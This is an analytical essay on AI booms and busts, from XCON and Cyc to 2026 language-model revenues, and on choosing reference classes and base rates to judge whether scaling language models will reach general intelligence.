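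XCON had about 750 rules when it reached DEC in 1980, and 2,500 a few years later. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of such a system. Most of the first engineers who worked on XCON knew little about AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it alone. DEC then set up a 14-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) describe XCON's performance at 6,200 rules as satisfactory, but say the program was becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

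In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total was about $9 million, well below even the lower estimate of XCON's savings. But the savings depend on the number of orders, while the upkeep depends mostly on the variety of parts. A computer maker with the same variety and a tenth of the orders might have saved $2.5 million to $4 million a year. Its upkeep would have cost about $4.5 million a year, even if only half of DEC's 59 people worked on XCON. So although XCON saved DEC money, it could be a poor guide to what expert systems would earn elsewhere.

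XCON also brought DEC no closer to a general system. When the company wanted a program to help sales staff tailor an order to a customer's needs, Carnegie Mellon designed another expert system, XSEL. DEC had to train more people to maintain it, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. Although the two programs dealt with the same products and passed orders from one to the other, XCON's success saved DEC little of the work on XSEL.

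### What became of the early expert systems

In *EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS*, Gill (1995) followed up a group of commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. He located them by telephone survey and collected detailed information on each one he found. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, but about a third were still thriving.

Most of the short-lived systems fell out of use because users didn't accept them, the developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from building the system to maintaining it. Only a minority had failed to meet their technical or economic goals, which is the explanation people usually give.

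There are reasons to be cautious about both findings. Systems that had vanished along with their companies would have been harder to find by telephone, so a third may be too high an estimate of how many survived. People who built an abandoned program may also prefer to blame management. Some of the managerial problems also have technical causes. If a program needs a specialist to change its rules, and half the rules change every year, losing one developer can end its use. A program that learned the changes by itself would have survived. Still, Gill's results are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that companies dropped expert systems because they didn't work.

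Senator adds another reason why working programs could disappoint. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that diagnosed perfectly would save the doctor little time. The firms that sold tools for building expert systems also struggled because their main product was an empty "shell", the part that chains rules together, while most of the cost lay in obtaining the rules. Customers wanted a program that already contained the knowledge for their industry. None of the four best-known vendors still exists.

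The technique outlived them. Software Memories' *AI memories* points out that the core of an expert system was what programmers now call a rules engine, and database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. An insurer might use a rules engine to send a claim to an investigator if it exceeds $5,000 and the policy is less than 30 days old. When fraud patterns change, an employee can edit the $5,000 threshold without touching the rest of the software. This is MYCIN's separation of knowledge from reasoning, applied to rules that the company has already decided on. The insurer doesn't have to interview specialists to discover the rules or expect the software to understand insurance.

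### Cyc, Deep Blue and Watson

Cyc moved to a private company, Cycorp, in 1994, as the consortium that had funded it was falling apart. Military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of Cycorp's funding until 2010, and since 2016 all of it has come from commercial work. Few small technology companies last so long. But Cyc's known commercial uses were ordinary, such as combining a client's databases or retrieving information, and IBM and Oracle sold similar services. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, and there is no sign that its supposedly deeper understanding gave the company a competitive advantage. Cycorp's clients were paying for competent software, so its revenue isn't evidence for Lenat's theory of intelligence.

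Deep Blue met its goal of beating the world chess champion and earned IBM a great deal of publicity. IBM never sold it as a product.

IBM tried to build a business on Watson after it won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, most ambitiously in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a version meant to advise on cancer treatment, then shelved it. In 2022 IBM sold the data and software of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Other products under the Watson name have had more success in some cases. Unlike quiz questions, which are short and have one agreed answer, patient records run to many pages and specialists may disagree about them. Watson's victory was technically impressive, but it predicted neither profit in medicine nor general intelligence.

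### The money in each boom

The roughly $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 would be about $3 billion in today's money. Sales were smaller than people had hoped. Gill mentions a forecast of a $4 billion market that was about ten times too high.

OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the figure from investor documents it had seen, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarises that report. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) uses the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to report that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

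| | OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating result before pay in shares | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $1.6 billion |
| Operating result including pay in shares | Loss of at least $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.7 billion |

(Anthropic's $1.6 billion also leaves out charitable donations that it did not make in cash.)

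Excluding stock-based pay, OpenAI lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Anthropic was close to breaking even.

The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months. Of this, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it might have to hand over became more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Most of the loss therefore reflects investors' optimism rather than money spent running the business.

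Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion. Subtracting first-half revenue leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or $184 million a day. If the old forecast referred to annual sales, Anthropic now takes in as much revenue in about a week as the expert systems market did in a year, even after adjusting for inflation.

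EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in infrastructure spending. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The $81 billion it raised in its November share sale would cover 9% of the total. The company has to keep growing very fast, or keep finding investors, to pay for what it has ordered.

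### What a crash would show

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, warned of a crash soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry* quotes him saying of investors, "They just all run for the exits as fast as they can." He recalled that AI systems in the 1980s made no money and that their makers couldn't find enough valuable uses for them.

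That condition doesn't describe 2026 very well, given the revenue, but a crash could still happen because share prices depend on investors' expectations as well as on sales. If investors value a company on the assumption that its sales will grow tenfold, and they grow only fivefold, the shares might lose half their value while customers are buying five times as much as before. The fall would show that investors had expected too much growth, so a sceptic couldn't take it as proof that the method had failed.

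Senator's three endings for a boom also depend on expectations. Suppose language models end up able to do half of all office work and never improve after that. This would be disillusionment if investors had expected them to do all of it, but an explosion (Senator's word for a boom that turns out to be justified) if investors had expected a tenth. Realism, his term for an ending in which enthusiasm shrinks slowly, is also compatible with models that can do a great deal. In all three cases, the method would have stopped short of general intelligence.

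In 1984 Drew McDermott, then at Yale, described a worst case for AI in which government programmes collapsed, startups failed, companies lost interest and everybody renamed their research projects. Much of this happened in the bust of the late 1980s. The US defence research agency DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Yet DARPA had also paid for self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon that became an important foundation for later vehicles, and driverless taxis now carry passengers. The end of the funding showed that DARPA had expected results too soon, but it was a poor guide to whether cars would ever drive themselves.

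Low returns for customers are also ambiguous evidence. Senator's paper, which appeared before most of Anthropic's revenue growth, cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. Gill's survey suggests one way to reconcile the failed trials with the revenue growth, since a trial can fail because staff won't use the system or because nobody is responsible for it.

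A crash would strengthen the sceptics' case if customers had cancelled because each new model could do no more of their work than the last. But the evidence would then be the lack of improvement, which researchers could observe in the models before any shares fell.

### What revenue shows

Conversely, the tens of billions of dollars that companies earn from language models don't show that the models are on the way to general intelligence. XCON, for example, saved DEC tens of millions of dollars a year and grew to more than eight times its original number of rules, but it still only configured computers. It became more valuable to DEC by covering more parts and more machines.

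Revenue can likewise grow without any gain in ability. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Landymore also reports that the company's October estimate of its annual revenue was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier, so some of the most impressive figures are uncertain.

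More importantly, total revenue doesn't show what customers are paying for. Landymore credits Anthropic's lead among corporate customers to its coding tools. A model that became superb at programming but stopped improving at everything else could earn an enormous amount, because programmers are expensive and there are millions of them. For several years, investors would see much the same revenue from it as from a model on its way to general intelligence.

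A breakdown of spending by type of work would be better evidence. DEC needed a new project for each job it wanted to automate, even for similar jobs. If law firms, builders and hospitals all pay for the same model, and its developer didn't adapt it for each of them, their spending is a sign of breadth. Renewals are especially useful evidence, because a customer who renews after a year has tested the model on ordinary work, including cases that no benchmark contains. Neither XCON nor Cyc ever had this kind of evidence, though it still wouldn't show whether the model's breadth came from transfer or from broad training.

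### What money does cause

Money matters to the scaling bet more directly because it buys computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, a constant budget takes 6.6 years to buy ten times as much, while a budget that doubles every year takes 2.2 years. In this example, a crash that froze budgets would slow scaling to about a third of its previous rate but wouldn't stop it.

It would also make the bet harder to judge, because progress would slow whether or not the method could still produce gains, and people would probably blame the method. People have already had this kind of argument about the years when OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat.

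Plentiful money can mislead people in the other direction, because a rich developer whose models generalise poorly can keep buying knowledge one field at a time. Its products would improve every year, and customers might not notice or care how the developer did it.

Customers also influence what developers work on. 金融界 reports that businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and businesses pay for reliable help with the work they already have. Their demand may lead developers towards general intelligence, since a model that can take over any office task would be worth more to them than one that only handles invoices. At Cycorp, customer demand led to business rules instead, and the income kept Cyc running long after Lenat had expected it to start learning by itself.

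## Choosing a fair reference class

People have compared language models to Cyc, to chess programs and to railway shares, and each comparison suggests different odds. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate to estimate a new case's chance of success. Six well-known AI methods that people once hoped would be enough for general intelligence all fell short, while chess programs and speech recognisers kept improving with more computation. Anyone who estimates the odds from past cases has to explain why one of these sets is the better guide.

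### The outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a course in judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long a draft would take to finish, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished some eight years later, but nobody ever used the textbook.

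In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The textbook passage reprinted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* illustrates two ways to forecast. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the plan and the details of the case, while one taking the outside view ignores most of those details and asks how similar cases turned out.

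Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, treats the base rate as a starting point. To guess the height of a woman in New York, one starts with the average for women in the city, then raises the guess after learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, but says the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

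Fox could recall several teams that had done the same job and reached the same stage, but we have no similar set of past attempts to reach general intelligence by training ever larger models on text.

### Every case belongs to many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups with different survival rates, fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major account of probability faces this problem in some form, not only those that define probability as a frequency, as many had thought.

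Hájek's answer was that probabilities are always relative to a class. Smith has one chance of survival given that he is English and another given that he is ill, but no chance independent of any class. This may be the right account of probability, but Smith's insurer still has to pick a number. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, had suggested using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For language models, the classes narrow quickly. There have been many AI methods, but fewer that learn, and the only learning methods that people have enlarged a millionfold are close relatives of language models.

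*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can limit the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with 100,000 customers can find out which classes predict deaths well, but there is only one bet on language models to check a class against.

This leaves room for people to choose the class that suits them. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) complained that people tend to pick their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He thought an outside view needed past cases that were almost interchangeable, and that none existed for the arrival of AI. The economist Robin Hanson (2005) replied that much looser comparisons can be useful. He proposed the class of cases in which someone predicted an event and claimed that it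 was unlike anything before it.

Yudkowsky later called this sort of argument "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he lists three reference classes for self-improving AI. One forum user grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the great accelerations in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life. Each choice had some basis in history, but they led to incompatible forecasts.

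Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for students who plan to finish an essay ten days early but always finish one day early, because their past essays are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. He thinks this isn't true of farming and AI. Hanson answered in the comments that the inside and outside views differ only in degree. He thinks people should compare the track records of the abstractions they rely on, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

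Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both began as bold, disputed ideas and led to impressive prototypes, Turing awards and startups with close links to universities. Relational databases became standard in nearly every large company, while the market for expert systems collapsed. A forecaster in 1983 who classed both as "software ideas that universities are turning into companies" would have had no reason to expect different results.

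Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people "taboo" the phrase "outside view" and say more exactly what they are doing instead. He had seen people use it for extrapolated trends, deference to experts, gut feelings about bias and the sense that an idea sounds like science fiction. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Kahneman's evidence supports only those uses, but the others gain credibility from it. Some readers thought a smaller change would be enough, such as saying "an outside view" to acknowledge that there are others. Kokotajlo's advice is useful here because several of the reference classes that people apply to language models are really analogies to four or five cases.

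### Methods that people thought would be enough

Sceptics usually start from a list like this one.

| Bet | What people hoped to get further with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search, from the 1950s | Faster search through possible steps, guided by rules of thumb | The possibilities multiplied faster than computers improved |
| Perceptrons, from 1958 | More artificial neurons and more training | A single layer could not represent some simple patterns |
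| Early machine translation, 1950s and 1960s | Bigger dictionaries and more rules of grammar | Programs lacked knowledge of the world, and most American funding ended after a critical report in 1966 |
| Expert systems, 1970s and 1980s | More rules from specialists | Some were useful, but they were brittle and costly to maintain |
| Cyc, from 1984 | More hand-written common sense | It never began to learn by itself |
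| Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992 | More logical deductions per second | Engineers built the fast machines, but not the intelligent programs that were supposed to run on them |

The Fifth Generation project was a Japanese government programme that cost roughly $400 million. Its planners wanted computers that could converse in ordinary language and reason from large stores of knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which the computer makes deductions from a program's facts and rules. They designed machines with many processors to make those deductions faster. Feigenbaum presented the project to Americans as a major economic threat. Britain started a research programme called Alvey, and Europe started one called ESPRIT.

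The list leaves out a good deal, and a determined sceptic could probably find ten failures. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, finished in 1971, moved imaginary blocks around a table and could answer questions such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it. Researchers hoped its techniques would lead to a general understanding of language, but they didn't. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration. The list could also include Rodney Brooks's robots, which were supposed to become intelligent by interacting with the world, and genetic algorithms, which breed better solutions from a population of candidates.

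A reference class built from a list of failed AI methods also tends to miss methods that did well under another name. IBM did not regard its statistical work on speech in the 1970s as AI, according to Communications of the ACM, and for many years neural network researchers called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. The class therefore overcounts failures, whereas survivorship bias usually overcounts successes.

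The reference class could not contain a success, because if an earlier method had reached general intelligence, nobody would be asking whether language models will. The base rate will therefore be zero until the first success, even on the day before it. The number of failures is more informative, because the first success could have come after one or two failures.

### Methods that absorbed computation

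Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision form a reference class in which scaling succeeded. In all four, researchers found a method that kept improving with more computation and eventually beat the alternatives. Sutton bases his bitter lesson on these same examples.

Two AI methods that eventually succeeded took decades to do so. IBM began its statistical approach to speech recognition in the 1970s, but consumers couldn't dictate continuous speech to a personal computer until the late 1990s. Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten ZIP codes in the mid-1980s and had them in commercial cheque readers by 1996, but neural networks remained marginal in AI more widely until the 2010s. It would have been wrong to write off either method after ten slow years.

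The list clearly over-counts survivors, because people chose the examples after they had succeeded. A fair list would include DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983. According to Communications of the ACM, DARPA assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and it funded massively parallel computers to bring that about. The programme's speech research went well, but much of the rest disappointed. The list should also include the Fifth Generation machines, which performed far more deductions per second without becoming much more intelligent, and Lenat's program Eurisko, which stopped finding new ideas however long it ran.

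The class also leaves out the hardest part of the question. Each successful system had a fixed target, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence, and none acquired abilities outside its own task.

### Measured trends and investment booms

Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including chemicals, memory chips and solar panels. For various past dates, they fitted several formulas to the data up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened next. The most accurate formula was Wright's law, which says that each doubling of the total amount ever produced cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20%, a product that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and about $33 after five. Moore's law, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Errors were larger for forecasts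 further into the future.

These technologies are a sensible reference class for the claim that loss will keep falling, since a scaling law is also a smooth curve that describes diminishing returns to more of the same. They don't help us judge whether lower loss leads to general intelligence, because a fall in the price of solar panels doesn't change what a panel can do. The sample also probably makes trends look more dependable than they are, because a technology gets into such a database only if somebody recorded its price and output for years, and people rarely do that for products that fail early.

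Investment booms are a poorer guide. Investors put far more money into British railways in the 1840s, bicycles in the 1890s, radio in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s than they got back in the short run, but all four technologies spread. Whether a forecaster counts these booms as failures or successes depends on whether the question is about investors' returns or the technology's adoption. The sample is also biased, because people remember the booms whose products they still use. Expert systems belong in the class, although much less money went into them, and so perhaps do many booms that only historians have heard of. An investor can learn something from this class about a possible crash, but almost nothing about what scaling can do.

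### Forecasts of failure and of success

Proponents point out that sceptics have been predicting the end of progress in neural networks for decades. In her 1983 textbook on AI, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss programs that start from a random network, as language models do, because none had had any success. In 2018 Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, might be approaching a wall, and the researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote in a widely read blog post that an AI winter was well on its way. In March 2022, less than nine months before ChatGPT came out, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Late in 2024, newspapers reported that the gains from larger models were shrinking, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss fell steeply.

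The next such forecast will not necessarily fail as well. Suppose a method improves for exactly 20 years and then stops, and that at the start of each year somebody predicts that it will stop within two years. Eighteen of the 20 forecasts are wrong, although the sceptics are right that the method has a limit. A long run of failed forecasts shows only that progress has lasted, which was already known.

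The class also leaves out sceptics who were right about other methods, such as Bar-Hillel on machine translation. Many of the forecasts have no date or definition of a wall, so nobody can score them strictly.

Forecasts of success have a poor record too. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from 1950 onwards, and reduced each to a single date. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to sound relevant but late enough that the forecaster is unlikely to be held to it. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these were spread over time much like the rest. They also tested a popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The joke seems unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the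 forecaster's expected death.

Their best-known result was that experts did no better than anyone else, and it came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The pair had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. Armstrong then compared the groups again:

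| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Of these groups, the people who had chosen to work on general intelligence were the most optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* adds that people who volunteer predictions in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A list of famous forecasts therefore includes too many from optimists. Their failures are a reason to discount bold forecasts, but not to believe the opposite of what those forecasts claim.

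The 2012 paper's distinction between grind and insight is more useful. Grind is progress from steady work and money, as in the decades of engineering behind Moore's law, and people can predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and it is very hard to predict when one will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2012. They found many forecasters who said that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, without showing that no new insight was needed. A scaling bet is a claim that only grind remains, so its supporters also need to show that AI requires no new insight.

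### Working out the odds

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of past cases into a probability. If s of n trials succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a short run of failures from implying that success is impossible. With no successes in six cases, it gives a 1/8, or 12.5%, probability of success. Using the four successes of computation instead gives 5/6, or 83%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

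The next step is to adjust for what people know about language models. A probability of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. If that evidence is ten times as likely when the bet succeeds as when it fails, the odds become 10 to 7, and the probability rises to 10/17, or about 59%. So a record of six failures and no successes, taken at face value, is not a very strong argument, because evidence of quite ordinary strength can outweigh it.

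But much depends on whether the evidence really is ten times more likely, and impressive evidence can fall far short of that. The figures below are rough guesses to illustrate the calculation, and each row starts again from 12.5%.

| Observation | Its chance if the bet succeeds | Its chance if the bet fails | 12.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls smoothly as resources grow | 95% | 80% | 14.5% |
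| One model is useful in many fields | 95% | 50% | 21% |
| Training a leading model in one field greatly improves it in unrelated ones | 80% | 20% | 36% |
| Each new kind of unfamiliar puzzle defeats the leading models at first | 40% | 80% | 7% |

Smooth loss curves hardly change the odds of success, because they would be likely even if the bet failed, as the steady curve for chess programs showed. A breakdown in the curves would have been stronger evidence. On the same guesses, a breakdown has a 5% chance if the bet succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails, so it would have cut the probability of success from 12.5% to about 3%.

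Strong transfer would be better evidence than breadth, because we would expect it from a system on its way to general intelligence and, unlike breadth, it is hard to explain any other way. Nobody has published the experiment in the third row for a leading model.

Multiplying all the rows together would be wrong. A model with strong transfer will nearly always be useful in many fields, so breadth deserves little extra weight once transfer has been counted.

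### Davidson's correction to Laplace

Laplace's rule implicitly assumes a 1/2 probability of success before any trial has taken place, and this assumption matters more than the six failures do. By this rule, the pioneers of heuristic search in the 1950s should have given the first method anyone tried an even chance of reaching general intelligence.

Davidson (2021) faced the same difficulty in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that estimated when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. He first counted every year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years up to 2036. But when research began, the same rule would have given implausibly high chances of success, 50% for the first year and 91% for the first ten years.

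Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a "first-trial probability" based on reference classes. In the version he used most, if this probability is 1/X, the chance after n failures is

1 / (X + n)

To choose X, he looked at four classes:

- Serious scientific fields that were trying to build an ambitious technology suggested anything from 1/300 to 1/50 a year. He considered this class the most relevant, but warned that his list of successful fields was a selective one.
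- Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 supplied an upper limit. If every hopeful project got generous odds, the method would predict an absurd number of inventions in the next decade.
- Inventions that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130 a year. They are very rare, and he assumed only two in all of history.
- Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170 a year. This class had the best data, but Davidson thought it the least informative, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building AI.

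If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, the chance for the next year after 64 failures is 1/364, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%. Davidson then counted increases in computation as trials instead of years. This raised his central estimate to 15%, because developers were adding computation so fast that many trials would fit into a few years. Averaging several versions gave him about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

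That 8% and Laplace's 12.5% for the six methods are close, but they are probabilities of different things. The 8% covers any method, including ones that nobody has invented, and has a deadline, whereas the probability for the language model bet covers a single method with no deadline.

Davidson finds that past failures matter little when the first-trial probability is low. If that probability is 1/300, 64 years without success lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Somebody who thinks the chance is tiny today must have thought so before research began, because the record of failure alone can't justify that belief.

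Davidson's approach deliberately ignores how close researchers seem to be, and the mathematical conjectures show that this can leave out important evidence. When the Riemann hypothesis had gone 167 years without a proof, Laplace's rule gave it a 1/169 chance of being proved in the next year, almost exactly the rate in Davidson's class. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. One proof doesn't refute the base rate, since rare events do happen. But that rate came from a time when only people were working on the problem, and anyone who knew that AI had produced hundreds of new results in October would have put the chance much higher.

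### When the failures have a common cause

The six failures weren't entirely separate pieces of evidence, though Laplace's rule treats them that way. Early machine translation, expert systems, Cyc and the Fifth Generation project all depended on knowledge that people had to write down, and all had trouble getting enough of it. If those four count as one failure, there are three in total, with heuristic search and perceptrons as the other two. The table shows how this changes the odds, using Davidson's formula with different starting points.

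| Chance given to the first method | After six failures | With tenfold evidence | After three failures | With tenfold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.5% | 59% | 20% | 71% |
| 1/10 | 6% | 40% | 8% | 45% |
| 1/50 | 2% | 15% | 2% | 16% |

Grouping the failures raises the estimated chance of success for language models somewhat in the first row and barely at all in the last. Adding four more failures has a similarly small effect. The starting probability matters much more, and it can't be derived from the list of past bets. Even with Laplace's generous starting assumption, the chance of success after ten failures is 1/12. Evidence ten times as likely if the bet succeeds as if it fails would raise that to 48%.

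A common cause can also count against language models, if they share it. Suppose that all six methods failed for a single reason, and let q be the probability that language models have the same fault and will fail too. If they don't have it, let their chance of success be a. Then

chance of success = (1 − q) × a

Laplace's rule gives a = 1/3 after one failure. The chance is then 25% if q is 25%, and 8% if q is 75%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises these chances to 77% and 48%, respectively.

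So a sceptic can't settle the matter by counting failures, because the value of q depends on whether language models differ in kind from the earlier systems, which is the dispute over premise 4 again. If someone lowers q because language models learn from text, they also can't include that fact in the tenfold evidence without counting it twice.

### Rules for a fair class

These arguments suggest some rules for anyone who wants to draw odds from past cases:

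- Decide what qualifies a case before looking at how it turned out. The condition should concern what the builders were betting on, since excitement and investment say little about a method.
- Judge all the cases by the same goal. Winning at chess isn't a success in a class about general intelligence.
- Look for forgotten cases, and for methods that did well under another name.
- Count failures with the same cause once.
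- Check whether the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. If it isn't, call the comparison an analogy and give it less weight.
- Imagine drawing up the list at an earlier date. In 2005, most people would have entered neural networks as a failure.

A past bet is reasonably comparable to scaling language models if its proponents planned to reach general intelligence by enlarging a method they already had, and then enlarged it a great deal. Few of the usual examples meet both conditions. Work on chess, Go, speech, vision, early machine translation and most expert systems had narrower goals. The founders of AI who worked on heuristic search expected the field as a whole to succeed, partly through new ideas. The perceptron attracted extravagant hopes, but Frank Rosenblatt's original machine had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights, and researchers largely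 abandoned the approach before anyone had enlarged it much. Cyc clearly qualifies. The Fifth Generation project is a borderline case because its engineers scaled up their machines, but its official aims stopped somewhat short of general intelligence.

This leaves one or two past cases, both of which depended on hand-written knowledge. If they count as a single failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of success, while assuming the first method had a 1/10 chance gives 1/11. Almost all of the difference comes from the assumed starting chance. The list of six looks like stronger evidence because it includes cases in which people were betting on something else. The strict class is fairer, but it is too small to support any confident number.

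The wider classes are still useful for parts of the question. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts do better on problems they can break into pieces, and the bet on language models splits fairly naturally into three claims. The first is that loss will keep falling as developers add resources. The technologies that Nagy's team studied are a good class for this claim, and their record is encouraging. The second is that more computation will keep improving skill at tasks with a clear target. Chess, Go, speech and vision are encouraging here too, after some allowance for the disappointments that people leave out. The third is that those skills will carry over to work that nobody prepared the system for. The only clear precedent for this is Cyc, which failed because it had no way to learn by itself, so forecasters have to get most of their odds for this claim from experiments on language models.
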